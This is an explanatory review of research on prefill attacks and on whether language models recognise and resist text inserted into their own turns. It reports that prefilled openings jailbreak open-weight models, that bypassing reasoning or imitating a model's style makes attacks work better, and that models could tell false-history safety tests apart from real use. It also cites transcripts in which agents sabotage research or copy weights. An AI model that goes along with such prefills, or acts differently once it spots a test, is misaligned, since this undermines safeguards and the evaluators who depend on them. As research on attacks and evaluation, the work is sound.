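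A model may also continue a harmful reply even when it has the information it needs to refuse. Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful replies and inserted the template's markers for the start of an assistant turn. Simple classifiers using the model's activations at these markers distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Classifiers using the activations at the last ordinary token did consistently worse. As the harmful text grew longer in one Llama model, the activations at the markers became easier to classify.

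When the researchers let the models continue after the markers, most of the well-aligned ones refused more than 95% of the time, and so did Claude Sonnet 4 after 500 tokens of harmful text. The markers put the model back at the start of a turn, where its training taught it to refuse. They also turn the harmful text from an unfinished sentence into something already said. Similarly, in the earlier experiments with irrelevant passages, the models best at identifying a bad passage were often the worst at abandoning it. A later section discusses models that disown harmful turns when asked about them.

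### Twenty-three kinds of opening

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the broadest test of prefill attacks so far, reported in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 strategies for writing the opening on 50 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The 179 requests in their main set are unambiguously harmful, and most are about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another language model, with its refusals removed, wrote most of the openings, with five variants for each combination of strategy and request.

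Two judge models assessed each reply without seeing the prefilled opening. One rated from 0 to 5 how much the reply would help someone cause harm, and the other labelled it harmful or not. The main results count an attack as successful only if the first judge gave the reply at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request the same number of times without a prefilled opening.

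With all 23 strategies available, attacks succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large recent models, with attacks succeeding on 75% of requests. The single most effective strategy against each model succeeded on more than 90% of requests for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next Instruct, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

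The two Qwen3-Next models differ in post-training, but where the opening was placed may also help explain their different results. Struppek and colleagues usually put it at the start of the reasoning trace in reasoning models, but at the start of the visible reply in Instruct. Placement made a very large difference in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When the opening was in its reasoning, the model mostly explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused, and even combined, the strategies succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning stage and wrote the start of the visible reply, the success rate was at least 99%.

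So this model's protection depends on reasoning about the request before it answers. It usually begins its reasoning with a short safety analysis, and it can still do that analysis after an inserted opening that is unlike its own reasoning. An opening that imitated the model's usual reasoning succeeded far more often, at a rate of 92.2%. A similar imitation raised the success rate against Qwen3-Next Thinking from about 32% to 54.8%.

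Other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, often wrote harmful instructions in the reasoning trace and then refused in the visible reply. Struppek and colleagues count these runs as successful attacks because the harmful text in the trace was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The late refusal fits the account of shallow training, since the visible reply is a new beginning where the model can refuse.

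### Why coherent openings work better

An opening succeeds more often when it fits the request. Across six large models, a general agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and an agreement that named the particular request succeeded on 47.1%. The three best strategies were more elaborate and averaged between 67% and 74%. Openings that broke up the text, for instance by reversing it or scattering symbols through it, were among the least effective.

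A model that has only agreed to help can still give a harmless answer, such as safety advice. But once the opening has committed the reply to the harmful subject, a refusal would contradict the previous sentence. This result therefore supports the idea that models tend to continue text coherently, and that these openings do more than skip the usual refusal. Otherwise, almost any opening that wasn't a refusal should work about equally well.

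The poor results for garbled openings are less informative, because a model may recognize them as foreign or out of character, or it may be unable to write a useful answer after them. An attack that damages the model's ability to answer will have a low success rate even if the model doesn't try to refuse. Struppek and colleagues provide some evidence for this second explanation. When they used similar openings with harmless questions, most strategies reduced the Qwen3-Next models' accuracy on competition math only slightly, and the losses came mainly from strategies that disrupted the text.

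gpt-oss-120b scored 96.2% on math, and bypassing its reasoning stage lowered that by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every strategy. The model still gave long, detailed answers to the harmful requests, most of which ask for general information and need little reasoning. Bypassing reasoning might make attacks less effective on technically harder requests. Neither judge checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the success rates measure the model's willingness to answer and the apparent usefulness of its answers better than their actual danger.

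### When every attack succeeds

Struppek and colleagues found no general relation between model size and vulnerability. They compared models of different sizes within families from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and in most families the success rate with all strategies was about the same at every size. The clear exception was the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, in which larger models were more vulnerable.

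They conclude that size alone doesn't improve robustness, which is fair as a warning to developers. But the flat results say little about whether larger models are more bound by the opening, because the rates were already close to 100%. A request counts as a success if any of 115 attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the rate is

1 − (1 − p)¹¹⁵.

With p = 4%, the reported rate is 99.1%, and with p = 40% it is practically 100%. So one model could be ten times as vulnerable as another on each attempt, and their reported rates would differ by less than one point. Real attempts on the same request aren't independent, so the exact numbers would differ, but the rate would still hide most of the variation between models.

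The ceiling also distorts the effect of the insertion (the success rate with the inserted text minus the rate without it). Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests harmfully at least once in 115 attempts, so an opening could add at most 17 percentage points. It could add far more in a model that normally refuses. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 would seem less bound by the opening than a safer model only because it refused fewer requests without one.

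A more informative test would use a single opening, tried once per request, on models of several sizes from the same family. The general agreement to help would be a good opening to use, since its average of 19.6% leaves room to rise or fall.

In the one family where size clearly mattered, larger models were more vulnerable, as the argument about better predictors suggests. This is weak support because larger models also write more useful answers, and the first judge's score depends on usefulness. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the mixture-of-experts architecture may explain the trend. The gpt-oss models share that architecture, but their results were too close to the ceiling to test the idea. The earlier experiment, which injected harmful thoughts during a harmless task, found a similar trend, with the smallest models resisting best.

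Comparisons between generations are no clearer. Struppek and colleagues see stronger internal safeguards in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking than in earlier models. But Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, is "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models, according to the company's pre-release testing report, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also more readily continued text in which it had supposedly begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the same, though Anthropic does not consider the behavior actively dangerous.

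Mythos 5 did better than its predecessors on a test with commands hidden in the results of software tools. After 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. So a new model can get better at ignoring outside instructions while getting slightly worse at abandoning text in its own turn. These comparisons don't isolate capability as the cause, because training also changed between the models.

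### Closing the interface

A company that runs its own model can stop customers from writing the start of a reply, which is called prefilling. Anthropic began withdrawing prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by October the change had reached its smaller models. Anthropic warns in its release notes that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, partly because a prefill can now return an error. The notes don't explain why Anthropic withdrew the feature, so security may not have been the only motive. Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, writes that Anthropic's migration guide recommends other ways to control a reply's format, such as structured outputs and instructions in the system prompt.

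Other restrictions block related attacks. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can't switch off the model's reasoning. Whatever its purpose, this change removes the option of bypassing the reasoning stage, an approach that was very effective against gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic's service also checks whether anyone has changed the text before a block of Claude's reasoning. Since November 2026, Anthropic has enforced this check for every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2.

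These measures still allow text the model didn't write to appear in the assistant's earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a developer who edits an earlier message can have the service drop the affected reasoning and process the request anyway.

Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 with separate classifiers to supplement the model's own refusals. These check requests and check replies as the model generates them, and Anthropic's service can stop a reply partway through. The classifiers can catch harmful text however the reply began, so they are useful against the attacks that shallow safety training misses.

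Developers of open-weight models can't impose any of this on people who download the weights, because those people control the whole prefix and can leave out external filters. Inserting turn markers into the reply also works as a defence only if the operator wants it to. Companies that host open models could refuse prefills, but Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' interfaces still support them.

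The remaining defense is training, whose effects are released with the weights. Recovery training would make prefills less effective, but a determined user can still edit the weights to remove refusals altogether. Struppek and colleagues tested edited versions of three models without prefills and found attack success rates of 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Prefills achieved roughly the same rates against the unedited models when the attacker could use every strategy.

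## Recognising and resisting text the model did not write

A model can detect a prefill, meaning that it reports the insertion when asked, and still follow it. It can also resist a prefill without detecting it. Both abilities matter in safety tests as well as in attacks, because researchers write false histories for models and observe what the models do next. A model that can tell its history is false may behave differently in such a test than it does elsewhere.

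### Detection and resistance on trivial questions

Harmful prefills make it hard to separate the two measures, because safety training can lead a model to reject them regardless of who wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 such questions, asked each model every question in seven wordings, and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way all seven times.

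They then inserted text favoring the other option in one of three places: unfinished reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. In the main experiment, the tested model had written this text itself when told to argue for the option it didn't prefer, so the style was close to its own.

A model counted as resisting if its final position no longer agreed with the inserted text. The detection question included a description of prefill attacks, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, in percent.

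| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier turn | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about untouched text, and it resisted inserted reasoning 48.6% of the time. When the inserted text was at the start of the answer, the model usually followed it, even when it later identified the text as foreign. It seldom identified an inserted earlier turn as foreign but often departed from it. After one inserted answer in favor of open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and accepted the inserted answer as its own, explaining that its "first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially".

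Detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 across eight models, all three places, and text for and against the model's preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never detected anything, but they sometimes resisted.

### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues also had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to 34%. Rewording had no consistent effect on resistance.

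Resistance depended mostly on whether the text matched the model's own preference. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed that preference as when it matched. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because a model can resist text that matches its preference only by giving up that preference. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison by using only text that opposed Opus 4.5's usual answer, and they sorted the questions by how consistently the model had answered them. Resistance rose steeply with consistency, while detection stayed about the same. So in these experiments, a model that resists seems to be returning to what it would have said anyway, and recognizing who wrote the text seems to contribute little.

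Authorship may still matter. When the writer of the inserted text first saw five of Opus 4.5's own answers to imitate, the model's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Its resistance also fell, but by less.

The researchers also tried the opposite, rewriting the inserted text in pirate dialect. Sonnet 4.5 denied writing 99.7% of it and Opus 4.5 denied writing 93.2%, but Haiku 4.5 denied writing only 36.7%, and DeepSeek V3 claimed almost all of it. A model that claims text in pirate dialect as its own probably isn't comparing it with its usual style.

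The wording of the question also made a large difference. When Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning. In 97% of these cases it cited something odd about the structure, mainly a visible tag marking the reasoning. The researchers used this tag because outsiders can't write in Claude's real reasoning field. But both untampered replies they print for this condition also contain the tag, so it may not be what allowed the model to detect the inserted text.

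The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about text inserted into real hidden reasoning. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), whom Wang and colleagues cite, concluded that models seem to rarely detect edits to their reasoning.

### Comparing a reply with an earlier intention

A model could recognize a word it did not write by working out again what it would have said, or by checking some record of what it had been about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) found evidence for the second method. Claude read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident.

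Lindsey then repeated the test, but before the forced reply he added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations. To obtain the pattern, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Claude now accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the reply, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Whether Claude accepts the word as intended therefore depends partly on the model's state before the word appeared.

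Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the comparison, showed the largest effect. But the effect measures how far a false intention can mislead a model, not how accurately the model detects prefills. A model that rederived its answer from the sentence could detect every prefilled word and show no effect. The Claude models also differed in post-training. In a related test of whether models noticed an injected concept, performance did not closely track capability among the models other than Opus 4 and 4.1.

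Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and had it report whether that opening was a prefill. Before the verdict, they replaced the stored intermediate results for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. Across five subjects, this lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four subjects and 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report. This may help explain why models rarely flag text they did not write unless asked.

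Models also react to foreign text without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the next-token distribution,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Post-trained models had lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The difference was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, although each size class contained different model families. In OLMo 3 32B, the effect was absent from the base model, appeared after supervised fine-tuning in the assistant's turn only, and spread and grew with later training.

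Part of this reaction comes from surprise. Entropy rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards the pattern for a surprising token. But the information that changed the explicit verdict was entirely outside the patterns for surprise and entropy. The reaction and the verdict use different mechanisms, so a model can have one without the other.

### Disowning harmful answers

A model can resist harmful inserted text more often without getting better at detecting that it was inserted. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with moral questions and questions about power-seeking and deception by AI. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of inserted reasoning, up from 48.7% on trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of inserted and untouched text that the model judged correctly, so guessing gives 50%.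 When the model objected openly, it blamed a loaded question or its own overthinking, and essentially never suggested that someone had inserted the text.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied the reverse problem, in which a model disowns text because it is harmful. They ran prefill attacks on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and then asked Lindsey's question, whether the model had meant to say that. Among requests where the attack changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended. The researchers define a recognition gap:

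P(model claims the answer | no prefill) − P(model claims the answer | prefill).

Without the first term, a model that disowned everything would get a perfect score. Qwen3 4B claimed only 5.5% of the harmful answers the attack produced, but its gap was small or negative, so it must have disowned most of its ordinary answers too.

Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had no clear positive gap. Above that size, the trend differed between model families. The gap rose steadily with size only in Gemma 3. It was largest at 8 billion parameters in Llama and at 14 billion in Qwen3, where it reached 74 percentage points.

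The two terms also compare different kinds of answer, because the model usually refused without the prefill and usually gave a harmful answer with it. A model that labels refusals as its own and harmful answers as not its own would therefore have a large gap, even if it could not recognize which text it had written.

Several results suggest that this accounts for much of the gap. About half of the Llama models' rejections cited a policy or ethical guideline, and about half of Gemma's cited a failure of safety protocols. Nguyen and colleagues then edited six models to remove an internal direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six, although removing a random direction also narrowed it in several. With harmless, off-topic prefills, the gap nearly vanished in the Qwen3 models but was at least as large as before in the Gemma models.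 So the Gemma models had some way of recognizing text they hadn't written, even when it wasn't harmful.

The answers also depended on the question. Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters almost always said no when asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, with or without a prefill, but they often said that they had not meant to give the answer. Perhaps they treated it as their own mistake, as Opus 4.5 did in the moral questions.

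Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to answer the question about intention correctly. The gap widened in all six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mainly because the models claimed more of their genuine answers. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. After the training, prefill attacks also became more successful against most of the models, by as much as 28.6 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B. This is likely because the same weights produce both the answer about intention and the continuation of the prefill, so training one also changes the other.

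### Resisting a push on the activations

Researchers can also test resistance without inserting any text. In activation steering, they add a pattern to the model's activations at every token it generates, which pushes the output towards a chosen subject. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question. (This is not the McKenzie who organized the Inverse Scaling Prize.) When Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions, it began by discussing standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued.

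Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of about 4,900 responses. The rate was below 1% for each of the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers set the steering strength for each pattern so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Without steering, they found no restarts in 7,892 responses. But only one large model showed the behavior, and the models also differ in architecture and training, so this isn't good evidence of a trend with size. The measure also misses any recovery that isn't explicit in the response.

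In a control experiment closer to an ordinary prefill, McKenzie and colleagues started an unsteered model's reply with off-topic text. The model restarted its answer between 7% and 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering still active, it restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of the restarts helped. The model can therefore detect the problem from the text alone, but in most runs it did not openly restart.

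Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject if it went off-topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the effect was larger in larger models. Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text, which raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28. In one condition, though, it also changed its answer after untouched text in 12% of cases, up from 1%. Both experiments suggest that models can resist more than they usually do when prompted to check.

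### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

Long transcripts from AI agents contain many clues that a model can mistake for signs of authorship. In one test, Wang and colleagues showed models synthetic transcripts in which an agent had begun to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging research or copying model weights to another computer. When asked afterwards whether the transcript was its own, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 88% of the time. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved this way, so they could not measure a false-positive rate, and the model might have disowned those transcripts too.

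The tests could include genuine transcripts when the tasks were harmless. On programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 instead denied doing most of its own successful work.

The testing software accidentally added another clue by attaching tags to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. The tested model received these tags, but a researcher using the normal transcript viewer could not see them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing them changed its attribution rate on chat logs by 24 percentage points.

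### Newer models and larger models

The experiment with trivial preferences can't rank models by capability. Each model answered only the questions on which its own preference was stable, 652 for Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. Since more stable preferences produce more resistance, a model could seem better at resisting foreign text only because its preferences are firmer. The experiment also left out many strong models because they don't accept prefills. Among the models tested, Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of inserted reasoning and Opus 4.5 detected 34%, but on different sets of questions.

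Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving 14 models the same 198 conversations. Each conversation had versions in which one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely that turn was to have come from a different source than the others. A model's score is the probability that a randomly chosen replacement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original, so guessing gives 0.5. The table lists 13 of the models, ordered from oldest to newest within each developer except Meta, whose two models came out together.

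| Developer | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.52, Sonnet 4 0.71, Sonnet 4.5 0.76, Opus 4.5 0.75, Opus 4.6 0.80 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 0.43, GPT-4o mini 0.36, GPT-4.1 mini 0.34, GPT-5.2 0.66 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.66, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.59 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B 0.51, Llama 3.1 70B 0.58 |

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI generally did better than older ones. Some of the improvement comes from comparing small old models with large new ones, but Sonnet 4.5 also improved on Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.6 on Opus 4.5. Of Google's two models, the newer did worse. The scores below 0.5 mean that some models treated replacements as less suspicious than originals, perhaps because modern models write more smoothly than the people and older systems that wrote the original conversations.

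A model could also score well on this task without knowing anything about its own style. The original conversations came from public datasets, so the model could simply notice that one turn was unlike the rest. The task is therefore not quite a test of self-recognition, but it is a reasonable measure of whether a model can notice edited history, which is what matters in many safety tests.

When the researchers told the models only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so unprompted. In one example, a passage about a software tool interrupted a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the passage the maximum rating of 100 when asked about tampering, but ignored it when told to continue.

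Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have probably become better across generations at detecting, when asked, text they did not write, at least up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. These models are now well behind the strongest ones, and the trend may have changed since. The evidence that detection improves with model size is weaker, because the recognition gap in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment rose steadily with size in only one of three model families, and it partly measures refusal.

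Newer models also tend to be better at not continuing misbehavior. In the transcripts of misbehaving agents, Claude 3 Haiku avoided continuing the misbehavior about 58% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 94%. Release date predicted this better than size did. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 92%, while the larger but slightly older Sonnet 4.5 reached about 76%. Wang and colleagues think Haiku's more recent safety training is the likely reason. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 continued its own supposed misbehavior more readily than earlier models. The Haiku and Mythos results both fit the view that resistance depends more on post-training than on capability.

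### Safety tests that use a false history

Developers use transcripts of this kind to find out whether a model that has started to misbehave would stop. If the model stops, it may be well aligned, or it may have recognized that the misbehavior wasn't its own. Let r be the share of transcripts that the model recognizes as false, a its rate of good behavior on those, and u its rate on the rest. The test measures

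observed rate of good behavior = r × a + (1 − r) × u,

but the developer wants to know u, because real misbehavior would come with a genuine history.

Suppose the observed rate is 90% and r is 88%, the share of transcripts that Opus 4.5 disowned. If the model behaved well every time it recognized a false history, u would be about 17%. If recognition made no difference to its behavior, u would be 90%. The test result alone can't distinguish these cases.

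The evidence so far points away from the worst case. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated, changing the style of the inserted text affected detection far more than resistance, and models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked. But r comes from asking models directly, and a model may consider the possibility of a false history more or less often than r suggests when deciding what to do. The warning experiment shows that considering it can change behavior a great deal. Models that reason at length before acting have more chances to consider it, and they may do so without mentioning it in their replies.

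A model may behave unnaturally after a prefill even if it never considers whether it wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B's entropy rose when a prefill departed from the topic the model had been about to choose. They conclude that behavior after a prefill differs from natural behavior, which also complicates using prefills in training.

The problem remains even if prefills are withdrawn from public interfaces, because researchers can still insert complete earlier turns. They can make those turns harder to recognize by imitating the model's genuine answers, and can check the raw requests for hidden tags. Imitation lowered both detection and resistance in the Claude models, so tests with clumsier insertions may have made models look more robust than they are. Researchers can also measure false positives by asking models about untouched histories. For tests of serious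 misbehavior, they would need transcripts in which the model had misbehaved on its own, which are hard to obtain.

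## Using a written opening to direct a model

An attacker might start a model's reply with a cheerful agreement, and a developer might start one with the first bracket of a data file. Both insert text to make the outcome they want more likely. If stronger models were more bound by their prefix, this technique would work better for both. The evidence is mixed, partly because stronger models often need less help.

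### Fixing the format

A researcher can score a model on a multiple-choice test by checking which option letter has the highest probability as the first token of the reply. This often fails with chat models because the most probable first token may be a word like "Sure", and a leading "A" may be the start of a sentence rather than a choice. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is" largely removes both problems, since a letter is then almost the only sensible continuation. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) compared such a fixed opening with instructions in the prompt. The opening was more reliable and usually led to higher accuracy.

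Such an opening contains no information about the question, so the higher scores probably come from answers that the ordinary method missed. This use should become less valuable as models improve, because a model that always follows an instruction to answer with one letter gains nothing from a prefill. Developers can also use structured outputs instead, where the software allows only tokens that fit a given format.

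### The same instruction in two places

An opening can also contain guidance. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) introduced *thinking intervention*, in which a developer inserts or revises text in the model's reasoning trace to steer the model. In the simplest version, software adds a prepared sentence when a trigger appears in the trace, such as the marker that opens the reasoning or the word "wait". The researchers found that intervening at the start of the reasoning worked best.

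Suppose a user asks for a travel itinerary without any commas. The researchers had GPT-4o turn the constraint into a reminder, "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." They either added the reminder to the user's message or started the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." They tested both methods on IFEval, a set of about 500 requests with constraints that a program can check. The table shows the percentage of replies that met every constraint.

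| Model | No reminder | In the message | In the reasoning | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

The reminder in the reasoning raised R1-Qwen 32B's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. The reminder in the message raised it by 4.8 points, so most of the gain came from repeating the constraint. Moving the reminder into the reasoning added only 1.9 points, or about ten requests. The position made no difference for the 7B model, and R1-Llama 70B did better with the reminder in the message.

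These results show no steady trend with size. Larger models fail less often to begin with, so the share of failures that the injected sentence removed is a fairer measure. As size increased, this share rose from 13% to 17% to 22% in the R1-Qwen models but fell from 20% to 3% in the two R1-Llama models.

A second test showed clearer differences between model sizes. The model did a task on data that contained an unrelated instruction, and the researchers measured how often it ignored that instruction. The injected sentence told the model to follow instructions in the task and ignore any in the data. The figures are again percentages.

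| Model | No reminder | In the message | In the reasoning | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 44.8 | 48.0 | 53.8 | 57.0 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 34.2 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 65.8 |

The sentence in the reasoning helped the larger models more. The gain was 15 points for R1-Qwen 32B compared with 3 for the 7B model, and 19 points for R1-Llama 70B compared with 9 for the 8B model. But the larger models also gained more from the reminder in the message. The difference between the two positions was small and didn't grow with size, so most of the trend probably comes from larger models being better at using an instruction wherever it appears. Using both positions at once helped the largest models far more than either position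 alone.

The 7B model's high starting score is also misleading, because some of its apparent resistance was a general weakness at following instructions. When the researchers moved the extra instruction into the task, where the model should follow it, the 7B model did so only 72.2% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the 32B model.

### One sentence about being honest

To make the models safer, the researchers started each model's reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." They tested this on XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests without the sentence, and adding it raised their refusal rates by around 40 percentage points.

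The sentence doesn't mention refusing or danger, so its effect fits the idea that a model continues in the character its prefix suggests. It also worked more precisely on larger models. R1-Qwen 14B and 32B answered almost as many harmless requests as before (a drop of less than two points), while the smaller R1 models refused more of them. But the gain depended heavily on earlier training, and was only about 10 points for QwQ 32B and 3 to 5 points for a version of R1-Qwen 32B that other researchers had already fine-tuned for safety.

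The sentence had less effect when it was placed later in the reasoning. When the user's message also contained a safety reminder, R1-Qwen 32B refused about 70% of harmful requests with the sentence at the start of its reasoning, and about 50% with the sentence in the middle or at the end. This matches the earlier finding that distracting passages usually do the most damage at the start of the reasoning. A longer, more explicit safety instruction raised refusals of harmful requests by about another 10 percentage points, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 10 points.

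The researchers explain the success of thinking intervention with maps of the model's attention, which show how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. During reasoning, the model attended mostly to its own trace and little to the user's message. This may be part of the explanation, but it predicts a larger advantage for the reasoning position than the commas test showed. The researchers also didn't insert a neutral sentence of the same length for comparison, so some of the effect could come from any change to the start of the trace. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", has a better design because it compares a sentence about the speaker's intent with two control sentences that have the same number of tokens.

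### Making reasoning longer or shorter

An instruction written into a model's reasoning only loosely controls how long the model reasons. In another thinking-intervention test, a sentence telling the model not to think too much shortened R1-Qwen 32B's traces by 23%, and accuracy on competition math fell from 90.8% to 90.0%. The sentence shortened QwQ's traces by only 4%, while a similar request in the user's message shortened them by 12%.

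Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a more direct method called *budget forcing*. To end the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that closes the reasoning block, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer. To extend the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there, but after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

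They tested this on s1-32B, a Qwen2.5 model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces. Repeated extensions raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high school students, from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the model got 17 right instead of 15. The gains leveled off after six extensions, and extending too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

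The choice of word made little difference. With its reasoning extended twice, s1-32B solved 16 AIME problems with "Wait" and 15 with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. On graduate-level science questions, each of the three words raised accuracy from 57.6% to 59.6%, while extending the reasoning without a word lowered it to 55.1%.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the method's two parts, cutting reasoning short and adding "Wait", separately. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning arose because cutting the reasoning short lowered scores at small budgets. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects, and s1-32B sometimes switched back and forth between a right and a wrong answer. The table shows four other models' average AIME accuracy and how often the first "Wait" left their answers unchanged, both in percent.

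| Model | Before | After one "Wait" | After two | Same answer after one "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

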